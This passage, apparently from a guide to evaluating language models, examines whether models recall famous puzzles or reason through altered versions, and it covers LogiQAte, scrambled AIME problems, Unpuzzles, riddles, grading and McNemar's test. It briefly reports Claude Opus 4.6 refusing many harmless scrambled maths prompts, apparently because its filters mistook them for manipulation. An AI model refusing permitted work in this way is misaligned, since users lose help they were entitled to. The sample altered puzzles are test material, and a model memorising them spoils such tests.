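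Disguising a puzzle does not always make it harder for people. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in another river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solution times and moves did not change measurably. Unlike Monster Change, which made every rule harder to check, the new characters left the rules as easy to apply as before.

As with the re-spelled olympiad problems, a model's failure on an equivalent rewording is weak evidence that it relied on recall unless the tester knows how much harder people find the new wording. The human studies mostly measured solution times, whereas tests of models mostly count correct answers. For a model in reasoning mode, the length of its working is more comparable to solution time than accuracy is, and it may show extra effort even when the answer is right.

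### LogiQAte

The largest drops attributed to equivalent rewording come from LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions that Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*. It has four parts:

- 272 logic questions ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. GPT-4o rewrote the premises with at least four logical transformations each, such as contraposition and double negation.
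- 300 family puzzles ask how two people are related. One relation in each becomes a longer chain, so that "brother" might turn into "sister-in-law's husband".
- 284 number series have a missing term. Planet names, sums of character codes or MD5 hashes replace the numbers. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a standard program computes from any text.
- 252 direction puzzles ask where a walker ends up. The new versions add detours that cancel out.

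The scores below are percentages of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. For the family puzzles, the second figure is for the longest chains.

| Model | Logic: original → reworded | Family: original → reworded | Numbers: original → encoded | Directions: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 → 56 | 52 → 45 | 77 → 60 | 64 → 44 |
| o4-mini | 92 → 68 | 69 → 41 | 60 → 57 | 62 → 45 |
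| QwQ-32B | 77 → 61 | 42 → 19 | 55 → 53 | 59 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 68 | 51 → 19 | 15 → 2 | 52 → 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 → 69 | 49 → 21 | 28 → 6 | 29 → 17 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 74 | 57 → 27 | 24 → 4 | 29 → 14 |

Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both the original and the reworded questions. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns and don't understand the questions. This would follow if the reworded questions had the same logic as the originals and were about as hard, but many differ in logic, difficulty or both.

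### Checking LogiQAte's equivalences

One of the examples that Borah and colleagues use to explain their method starts from the premise "Humans are mammals". The rewritten version, slightly shortened, is: it is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Write N for "something is not an animal" and H for "some human is not a mammal". The new premise is

not (if N, then H).

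An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Denying it therefore amounts to

N and not H,

or "something is not an animal, and every human is a mammal". The second part is the original premise, but the first part is new. In a world that contained only a farmer and a goat, all humans would be mammals and the rewritten premise would still be false, because everything there is an animal. The two are not equivalent. The mistake is easy to miss because the real world is full of things that aren't animals.

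Adding a premise can change the right answer only if the conclusion didn't already follow, because the new premise could make it follow. Borah and colleagues used two human checkers and a theorem prover, which is a program that checks logical proofs. The prover works on formulas, so it can't detect when an English sentence doesn't match its formula.

They also print four reworded questions that GPT-5 got wrong, one from each part of the test. Three of these four are faulty.

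The logic question is about the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. In the original, any game that sells more than a million copies gets into a top-ten list, *Zelda* sold more than a million, and so it is on the list. In the rewritten premise, selling a million copies is "a necessity for it not to be excluded", which makes the sales a requirement for getting in but no longer a guarantee. GPT-5's response included this point, and Borah and colleagues count it as a reasoning error. Another premise in the question denies an "if … then" statement and contradicts itself, because it implies both that no Japanese maker of video games exists and that one created *Zelda*. Contradictory premises logically imply everything, so one could still defend the official answer, but not for the reason intended.

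In the family puzzle, V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The reworded puzzle replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson", who is V's father. The boy is now the son of V's father's only son, so if V is male, the boy is V's own son. GPT-5 gave that answer, but the official answer was still "brother".

In the direction puzzle, two people set off in opposite directions. After each kilometre, one always turns left and the other always turns right, and they meet after 3 km. The reworded version adds a banyan tree, a barking dog and a sugarcane seller, but doesn't say that the two people set off in opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both started north and answered 4 km.

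Only the number question shows a real mistake. GPT-5 decoded the hashes and found that the missing term was 31, but it answered with a later term, 141.

Four examples can't show how common faulty questions are in the set, and the undergraduates' score of 99% suggests that they may be rare. But people who knew what a question was meant to ask could have given the intended answer without noticing the fault. Faulty questions would also help to explain why GPT-5 scored highest in the table on the original logic questions but lowest on the reworded ones, where it scored 18 points below the older and weaker GPT-4o. A model that follows the literal wording closely will lose more marks when that wording no longer matches the official answer.

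Even the sound questions often take more work. In one example, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes a walk with six legs. If a model handled each leg correctly 95% of the time, it would get about 90% of the two-leg walks right (0.95²) and 74% of the six-leg ones (0.95⁶), so its score would drop even if it hadn't memorized any answers. The family chains also add steps, and many of them change the meaning. An unmarried brother isn't anyone's husband, and a sister-in-law's husband may not be a blood relation. The hashes test whether a model can look up or remember codes before it starts on the series, so a model that fails there may still be good at finding patterns in numbers.

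Borah and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for memorisation directly, using a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The reworded questions scored higher than the originals. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on memorised patterns when the wording is obscure. But the reworded questions were written after the model was trained, so it can't have memorised them. The higher scores may have another cause, such as stock phrases that recur throughout the reworded questions.

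### Scrambled text with the key supplied

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) avoided faulty rewordings by having a program make every change. They altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. A second program confirmed that each change could be reversed exactly. In 12 of the 13 cases, the prompt also explained how to undo the change.

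| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Words | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replacing words with their opposites and defining them back; wrapping words in meaningless symbols |
| Mixing | Alternating the problem with another one by line, by word or by character |
| Order | Reversing the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word |
| Layout | Writing the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth in rows or columns |

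Averaged over all the changes, the strongest models lost little accuracy, with drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%.

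The layout of the text could greatly affect scores. With the 2024 problems written back and forth in rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When the same text was in columns, they scored 65% and about 1%. Changes like these break words into single characters, which models that read in tokens rarely have to reassemble. Golikov and colleagues also cut off every answer at 32,000 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong. On the rectangle task, the small model Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so the limit may have caused some of the failures.

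Another experiment shows how decoding could hurt the reasoning that follows it. Golikov and colleagues gave the models several unscrambled competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when they had it alone. In the models examined internally, the middle and later layers still gave 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last. A long rewording might lower a model's score in the same way, by making it write more before it reaches the question.

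Double negation is the only one of the 13 changes that uses an ordinary logical equivalence, and all eight models handled the word changes relatively well. By contrast, GPT-5's score fell 42 points on LogiQAte's logic questions. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects differ and LogiQAte combines several transformations. Still, it suggests that obscure or faulty sentences lowered scores on LogiQAte more than the equivalent logic itself did.

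Scrambling doesn't rule out recall, however, because a model that has decoded the text can recognise the published problem and repeat its answer, as it can with a translated prompt. If a tester wrote the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle around the edge of a rectangle, the test would mainly measure how well the model can read text in that layout.

### Changing the order, or one rule at a time

The order of the rules makes no logical difference either, because "P and Q" is true in the same cases as "Q and P". But it can make a practical difference when each step of an argument depends on the one before. A reader who gets the facts in the order they are needed can draw each conclusion immediately, while a reader who gets them in reverse has to keep going back. Golikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind by reversing the order of the sentences, although they told the model about the reversal.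 Every open model lost accuracy on the order changes as a group, but that group also includes reversed words and letters, so the loss can't be attributed to sentence order alone.

Order should matter less in the river crossing, because both safety rules apply after every crossing and neither depends on the other. The three items can be listed in six orders and the two rules in two, which makes twelve versions of the prompt with the same solutions. If the model's first move depends on which item is listed second, the model is probably filling in a template by position.

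Contraposition needs a test of its own as well. It is one of the transformations that Borah and colleagues used, but always combined with at least three others, so their results can't show what it does by itself. A tester can use the forms in the first table to change one thing at a time. As with translation, the tester should start from a role swap, so that the published answer is wrong. Here is the version in which the cabbage is in both conflicts, with each rule as a denied combination:

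> A farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. The wolf and the cabbage must never share a bank while the farmer is on the other one. The goat and the cabbage must never share a bank while the farmer is on the other one. How can the farmer get all three across?

The contrapositive version replaces the two rules with these:

> If the farmer and the cabbage are on opposite banks, the wolf and the cabbage must be on opposite banks too. If the farmer and the cabbage are on opposite banks, the goat and the cabbage must be on opposite banks too.

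In both versions the cabbage has to cross first. The prompts are similar in length and describe the same ten arrangements, but they may not be equally hard. The contrapositives start from the situation the farmer creates whenever he leaves the cabbage behind, so they may be easier to plan with, though more awkward to read. Giving both versions to people who don't know the puzzle would show which effect is stronger for them. If people do equally well on both and a model solves only one, the model is probably sensitive to the form of the rule rather than the difficulty of the logic.

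## Altered puzzles in familiar wording

A model that always gives the published river-crossing solution will pass every translation of the puzzle and every equivalent rewording that keeps the familiar names and roles. It will fail when the items swap roles, but a model that fits the right items into the old pattern of moves will still pass. Both models can fail an altered puzzle, because the old pattern is wrong or needlessly long for it.

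### Three altered crossings

This version of the puzzle asks for a number, which makes a needlessly long plan count as a mistake:

> A farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer isn't there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. What is the smallest number of crossings that gets all three across safely? If it can't be done, say so.

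The answer is seven. If the second sentence is instead "The boat holds the farmer and all three," everyone can cross together, and the answer is one.

Another version keeps the original boat but changes the third sentence to "If the farmer isn't there, the wolf will eat the goat, but the goat has a muzzle on and can't eat anything." The farmer then only has to avoid leaving the wolf alone with the goat. He can take the goat over, come back alone, take the cabbage over, come back again and fetch the wolf. This plan takes five crossings, which is the minimum because moving three items one at a time requires three trips over and two back.

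Changing the same sentence to "If the farmer isn't there, the wolf will eat the goat or the cabbage, and the goat will eat the cabbage" makes the task impossible. The farmer can take only one item on his first trip, and one of any two he leaves behind will eat the other.

| Change | Correct answer | What happens if the farmer follows the published plan |
|---|---|---|
| The boat holds everything | 1 crossing | Nothing gets eaten, but he makes six crossings too many |
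| The goat eats nothing | 5 crossings | Nothing gets eaten, but he makes two crossings too many |
| The wolf also eats cabbage | Impossible | The wolf eats the cabbage during the first crossing |

The answer "seven" means something different in each case. With the big boat, it probably means the model ignored the sentence about the boat or took it for a mistake. With the muzzled goat, a model could also reach seven by finding a legal plan and not looking for a shorter one. In the impossible puzzle, a model that checks who is left on the bank will find the problem at the first step. Every version, including the original, should end with "If it can't be done, say so", because using the sentence only in the impossible puzzle would give the answer away.

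An alteration can also make a puzzle harder. In the *GIM* crossing by Patel and colleagues, a passenger weighs 60 kg, the raft has a 70 kg limit, and a dove provides 5 kg of lift when someone holds it. A model might fail that puzzle because it recalled the textbook solution or because it lost track of the weights. When the altered puzzle is trivial, difficulty is much less likely to explain a failure, but the tester still needs a version with the same logic in fresh wording, as in the two-by-two plan.

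### Two chickens and other trick questions

Altered river-crossing puzzles became a popular joke in 2024. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked ChatGPT how many crossings a farmer needs to get two chickens over a river in a boat with room for one person and two animals. ChatGPT answered five, though the farmer needs only one. FavTutor quotes Gowers proposing a "crapness ratio", the model's answer divided by the correct one, and challenging others to beat his score of 5. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a case where GPT-4o planned nine crossings even though the user had said the farmer didn't need to cross.

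People were sharing the funniest failures they could get, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often the models failed. FavTutor adds that the latest ChatGPT model at the time answered the chicken puzzle correctly.

Some of the answers also show that a model can recall the danger in a puzzle without recalling the moves that avoid it. A writer for International Policy Digest gave ChatGPT a version with a toothless wolf, a dead goat and a plastic cabbage, and left out the rules about eating. ChatGPT called this a classic river-crossing puzzle and warned about leaving the wrong items together. It then had the farmer take the plastic cabbage first, which in the original puzzle would leave the wolf with the goat.

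The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, collected dozens of altered puzzles and riddles. One prompt keeps the farmer, wolf, goat, cabbage and usual rules but asks only how to get the goat across the river, so the farmer can take it in one trip. All the models cpldcpu tried gave the long solution to the original puzzle. In another prompt, a man and a sheep have a boat that carries both, and some models took precautions against the man eating the sheep.

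cpldcpu compares these mistakes to the Einstellung effect in people, who may go on using a routine they have learned when the problem in front of them no longer calls for it. The notes from January 2025 also record that models had steadily improved at these prompts, especially after OpenAI introduced o1.

Changing one number can make a famous puzzle impossible. In the bridge and torch problem, four people have to cross a bridge at night with one torch. At most two can cross at a time, and a pair walks at the slower person's pace. In the usual version, they need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes and can all cross in 17. *Misguided Attention* changes the 2 to a 3 and keeps the 17-minute limit, but the two best strategies now take 20 minutes. The fastest person can escort the others one by one (3 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 10). Or the two fastest can cross first and one can bring the torch back, so that the two slowest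 can cross together (3 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3). A model that produces a 17-minute plan must have made a mistake, which a tester can find by adding up the times.

Not every prompt in the collection works as an altered puzzle. In one "modified" river crossing, a bunny would eat a demon and the demon would eat a scientist. The demon takes the goat's place, so the published plan still works. In an "easy" puzzle about an island of truth-tellers and liars, A and B call each other liars. Either could be the truthful one, so there is no way to tell who is who. A total score on the collection would therefore mix several kinds of test. The collection dates from May 2024, with additions in October 2024 and January 2025, so newer models may have trained on the prompts. A correct answer to the two-chickens question could now come from recall as well.

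Models still made this kind of mistake in 2026, in a test based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to win the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. *Misguided Attention* includes a version with two cars and one donkey, in which the host reveals a car. The first choice is a car two times in three, so the contestant should stay. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also used a variant in which the right answer is not to switch, and several models recommended switching.

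### Ninety-seven puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues, who made the chameleon puzzle trivial by changing one number, did the same kind of thing to 97 well-known puzzles and called the collection Unpuzzles. For instance, a puzzle about finding one counterfeit coin among twelve became a puzzle in which all twelve are counterfeit. Four people marked the answers by hand. The 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues also retold in a new setting are those with a number or a category as the answer. These are the percentages correct for six of the models:

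| Model | 97 originals | 97 trivial versions | 64 originals | 64 trivial versions | 64 trivial versions, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the trivial versions. Calculated from the scores in Malek and colleagues' table, the drop ranged from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, but they give the range as 9.1 to 54 points in their text.

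The two sets of scores are also inconsistent. o3's score of 87.6% on the 97 originals means 85 correct answers, and its 73% on the smaller set of 64 means about 47. That would leave 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles, so the two sets of scores must come from different answers or different marking. This matters most for o3, because the familiar wording seems to have misled it on the full set, where its score fell 13 points, but not on the smaller set, where its score rose two points.

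The puzzle selection also makes the effect of familiar wording look larger. Writers of the trivial versions were told to try each one on large models and start again if the models got it right, a practice Gardner and colleagues had warned against for contrast sets. The retold versions went through the opposite filter. Either o1 or a version of Gemini wrote each one, then had to solve it or write another.

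The study kept familiar versions that models failed and retold versions that a model solved. That selection would produce a gap in the direction the study found even if familiarity had no effect and small accidents of phrasing decided whether a model got an easy question right. The gap was also fairly small, at nine points for o1 (about six of the 64 questions) and five points for o3 (about three). All nine models did better on the retold versions, including models that hadn't written any of them, but phrasing that is clear to one model is probably clearer to the others too. There were also no retold versions of the original puzzles for comparison.

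The wrong answers are stronger evidence of recall. Malek and colleagues counted how many of each model's 97 answers to trivial puzzles contained assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found 76 for GPT-4o, 38 for o1 and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of o1's 38, 22 were wrong and nearly identical to the original solution. Another six reached the right answer, so a check of accuracy alone would not have caught them.

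One of those six was the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can all turn maroon by pairing off, one purple with one yellow. The standard proof that the original is impossible uses remainders after division by 3. OpenAI's o1 repeated that argument with the new numbers, found that it no longer ruled out a solution, and answered "yes" without describing how the chameleons could do it.

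In another trivial puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. In the original, every bird is a duck and the answer is three. The model o1 answered three to the altered version as well, and its explanation was that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

In the collection's river-crossing puzzle, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg must cross with 20 kg of supplies. Their boat can carry 100 kg in the original and 300 kg in the trivial version. Given the trivial version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated a total load of 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and planned five crossings.

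The answer to the original puzzle is nine, not five. One trip in the plan also carried 170 kg, more than the original boat could hold. So Claude was not repeating a stored answer. It seems to have kept the general pattern of a river-crossing solution, in which people cross in small groups and someone brings the boat back, and fitted the new numbers into it. That is closer to template matching than to recall, and grading answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish the two.

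### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* applies the same idea to 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The question is how this is possible, and the answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday and the question is the same, but the answer is now that Monday comes after Sunday.

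Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, in a separate session every time, for a total of 5,400 responses. The models scored 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered twins, whereas people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered twins.

These figures come from lenient marking, which accepts any answer that makes sense. One riddle asks how three girls can share an umbrella without any of them getting wet. The intended answer is that it isn't raining, but a big umbrella would also work. When only the intended answers counted, people's score on the riddles fell to 36.7%, while their score on the altered versions hardly changed.

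The models had probably seen the riddles in training, and Fascendini and colleagues tested this directly. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. They chose 40% after trying other lengths. With 20%, it was often unclear which riddle it was, and with 60%, much of what remained was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original in the same order, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. The table gives the results for six of the models, with their scores on the questions.

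| Model | Riddles continued nearly word for word | Riddles answered correctly | Altered twins answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that could continue more of the riddles also solved more of them. Fascendini and colleagues then analysed individual riddles, using a statistical model that accounted for riddle difficulty and each language model's overall ability. The better a language model could continue a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. A one-standard-deviation increase in the continuation score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for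 the twin. If a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, this increase would change its chance of a correct answer to about 59% for the riddle and 43% for the twin.

This is better evidence of recall than the drop in average scores, because badly written twins should be hard whether or not a model had memorised the originals. But a model that has memorised a riddle won't necessarily repeat the original answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each continue 13 of the 30 riddles nearly word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered twins. It must have been better at detecting when the memorised answer no longer applied, or less likely to treat the riddles as trick questions.

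None of the 5,400 responses used a reasoning mode. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little room to notice and correct a mistake. The results therefore describe quick answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 might do much better on the altered twins if it could reason through them before answering.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues provide some evidence on that question from their 149 altered puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 89 of them but failed 60, and GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 44. o3 alone solved 48 puzzles, and GPT-4o alone solved three. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but o3 also did much better than GPT-4o on the trivial puzzles.

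The comparison with people in *The Riddle Riddle* also has a weakness. Each participant answered three riddles and three altered riddles in random order. Someone who had just seen a question with a plain answer could guess that others might have plain answers too. The models received each question separately, so they had no such hint. A fairer test would give the models six questions in one session, or give each person only one.

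### When the model may be correcting a mistake

Suppose a stranger asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. Most people who ask a question like this are telling a riddle, so it is sensible to look for a trick, or to assume that the stranger has misremembered the riddle in which the horse is named after a day. A model that gives the riddle's answer may likewise have read the question correctly but treated it as a misquoted riddle.

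Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used an altered version of a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the solver has to find the probability of a collision. The ants avoid one only if they all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the answer is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and never collide. Three models answered 3/4, and one of them explained that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The altered phrase is strange enough that many people would do the same, so it is hard to call this a failure to read.

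Fascendini and colleagues discuss this objection as it applies to riddles. If nearly every riddle-like question in the training data has a trick, expecting one is a rational statistical inference. They reply that calling this rational makes no difference, because the models still don't check whether the particular question needs a trick. Their results partly support this reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered twins, and people did so in 11.6%, so a good reader can tell from the question alone that it has no trick. But the reply doesn't cover a model that does check, sees that the question is unusual and decides that the user made a mistake. That model has followed the rules in the prompt far enough to know that they differ from the familiar ones.

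Assuming a slip is more reasonable for some alterations than for others. Suppose 1,000 people want to ask the original chameleon puzzle and one in a hundred types 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, producing ten accidental copies of the trivial version. If only two people ask the trivial version on purpose, the odds are five to one that any given copy is a typing error. By contrast, hardly anyone would write "The boat holds the farmer and all three" by accident. A tester can therefore weaken the objection by changing a whole phrase instead of a single number or word.

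The objection that the model took the change for a typo also fails when its answer shows that it accepted the altered fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 300 kg limit throughout its answer, so it can't have taken 300 for a typo of 100. A typo also wouldn't explain why o1 replaced a chicken with a duck. A model that suspects a typo can also mention it, as one did in the ants puzzle, or answer both versions of the question.

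Another way to deal with the objection is to rule out a slip in the prompt:

> The wording of this puzzle is exactly as intended, even if it resembles one you know. Answer the question as written.

This note should also go on the original puzzle and the fresh wordings, so that it doesn't mark out the altered ones. But it tells the model what to look for, and a model that reads carefully after a warning may not do so in ordinary use. The story can serve the same purpose less obviously. If the farmer "has hired a ferry with room for himself and all three", that explains the bigger boat, and the reader has no reason to suspect a mistake.

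Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a prompt that included the rule "NO external knowledge or memorized solutions" and a ban on assuming standard interpretations. Five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points on the altered puzzles. The best of them, a Qwen model, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. If unstated assumptions had caused most of the errors and the models had followed the ban, the gains should have been much larger. The gains can't all be credited to the ban, because the prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer.

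To isolate the effect of the assumption, a tester can run the big-boat puzzle with and without the note, changing nothing else. If the model answers "seven" both times, it wasn't correcting a supposed mistake, unless it also ignored the note. If it answers "seven" without the note and "one" with it, it can use the sentence about the boat. Its first answer could then have come from assuming a mistake or from not paying attention to that sentence. The model's written working may show which, for example if it remarks that the boat is unusually large and then solves the usual puzzle anyway.

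## Running the test, scoring answers and counting differences

A model might solve the original river crossing and fail the version with the big boat on one run, then do the opposite on the next, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. Before attributing the difference to the wording, a tester has to keep everything else the same and measure how much the answers vary when the same version is run repeatedly.

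### Settings

Two scores on the same test can be hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes this to differences in how testers set up the test and how they access the model. The Decoder reports that four popular testing programs use different prompts and temperature settings, even for established tests. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is. At zero, the model nearly always picks its most probable word.

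A tester can avoid most of these problems by doing the following, in order:

1. Record the exact version of the model. "GPT-4o" has referred to several releases, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which repeated an older experiment, specified the one from 6 August 2024.
2. Choose the reasoning mode and the temperature, and use the same ones for every wording. Some reasoning models only run at a temperature of 1.
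3. Set the token limit far above the length of a correct answer and its working.
4. Decide whether the model may run programs or search the web.
5. Start a new conversation for every prompt, so that the model can't copy an earlier answer or notice that the puzzle has changed.
6. Run each prompt several times, mixing the order of the wordings in case the company changes its service partway through.

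Tools matter a great deal for river crossings, because a model with web access can look up the published solution, and one that can run programs can write a breadth-first search to find the route. *The Illusion of Thinking* ruled out tools because standard programs for such puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared this to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The comparison is fair if the test is about what the model does without help. But a model that turns the stated rules into a correct search has used those rules, so it is also worth running the test with tools and reporting those results separately. Runs with tools can fail for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. Anthropic points out that a brief jump in memory use can shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

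### Grading the plans

A program should grade the plans, because people easily miss an unsafe bank. If the prompt asks for a numbered list of loads, the grader can replay the crossings. For each crossing, it checks that the load fits in the boat, that every item in the load was on the farmer's bank, and that the items left behind are safe together. At the end, it checks that everything has crossed. The grader is simpler than the program that checks the puzzles, because it follows only one route.

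*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* marks a whole answer wrong if it contains a single unsafe arrangement. This rule is right for deciding whether a model solved the puzzle, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake on the first crossing from one on the last, so the grader should also record where the first mistake occurred.

Some answers contain no plan to grade, so the record needs more than "right" and "wrong":

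| Outcome | Example, with the cabbage in both conflicts |
|---|---|
| Solved | A legal plan that gets everything across |
| Broken rule | The goat goes first, leaving the wolf with the cabbage |
| Incomplete plan | Every crossing is legal, but the goat is still on the near bank at the end |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Cut off | The model reaches the token limit before giving a plan |
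| Unreadable | The answer isn't in the requested format |

If a model solves 70 of 100 puzzles, breaks a rule in 10 and gets cut off in 20, its score is 70% with the cut-off answers counted as wrong and 87.5% without them. Reporting both figures shows how much the score depends on that choice. The same choice would have mattered for Claude's refusals of scrambled text. *The Illusion of Thinking* analysed only answers that followed the requested format, so readers can't tell from its scores how often each model failed to do so.

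The tester should then read a sample of the wrong answers. A program can flag any plan that matches one of the two published solutions, but a person is needed to notice that an answer mentions a goat when the puzzle has a lynx, or assumes the usual boat when the puzzle has a larger one. A wrong first move could match the published one by chance, since the farmer has only four options, but a model is very unlikely to produce all seven published crossings that way. A few correct answers are worth reading too, since Malek and colleagues found some that relied on the original puzzle's argument.

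### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a model's results differ between repeated runs on the same wording. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 100 puzzles, independently on every run. Two runs disagree on a puzzle if the model solves it the first time and fails the second, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Two runs of the same 100 puzzles will therefore give different results on about 18 of them. Anyone who compared one run of the originals with one run of the translations and found 18 different results might wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to language.

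The total scores vary less because many of the changes cancel out. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √18, or about 4.2 points. A gap of eight points or more, in either direction, occurs in about one comparison in thirteen.

A model can average 90% with less noise than this. If it always solves 90 of the puzzles and never solves the other ten, its two runs agree completely. The expected rate of disagreement is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) over the puzzles, where *p* is the model's chance of solving each one. Testers can't work that out from the total score, so they have to run the same wording at least twice and count the puzzles on which the results differ.

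### Testing a drop in the score

Now suppose a tester has 100 base puzzles and one variant of each. A model solves 92 of the originals and 84 of the variants:

| | Variant solved | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 81 | 11 | 92 |
| **Original failed** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The 86 pairs with the same result on both versions can't show which version is harder, so McNemar's test uses only the other 14. If the change in wording made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour the original or the variant, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates the probability that 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3.

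There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of tosses. The number with three heads or fewer is 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 = 470, and the same number have three tails or fewer. The probability is therefore

*p* = 2 × 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.057.

The p-value of 0.057 is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It means that if the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 5.7% chance that the wording made no difference. The result is suggestive, so it makes sense to test more puzzles.

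The same eight-point drop can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many pairs differ:

| Solved only the original | Solved only the variant | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.15 |

Testers should therefore publish the result for every pair, since nobody can recover the split from the totals.

If the true rates were 11% and 3%, an experiment with 100 pairs would reach significance slightly less than half the time. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect the drop four times out of five. With *d* as the proportion of pairs that differ and *δ* as the drop, it is

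*n* ≈ (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*².

For *d* = 0.14 and *δ* = 0.08, the formula gives about 170 pairs. The exact test is a little stricter than the one the formula is based on, so 190 is safer. If 24% of the pairs differed, as in the last row of the table, the formula would give nearly 300.

Few testers could find 190 famous puzzles. Malek and colleagues had 97, and *The Riddle Riddle* had 30. Repeated runs help by reducing the noise within each puzzle. In the 0.9 example, ten runs of each version reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 4.2 points to 1.3. But entering those runs in McNemar's test as separate pairs would treat ten runs of one puzzle as ten different puzzles, making the evidence look much stronger than it is.

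The tester should first average the runs for each puzzle and then compare the puzzles. The tester can estimate the uncertainty by drawing 100 puzzles at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average drop. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the drop. If the only base puzzle is the wolf, goat and cabbage crossing, 60 runs of each wording can show that the model does worse on one wording, but not that it does worse on altered puzzles in general.

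### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

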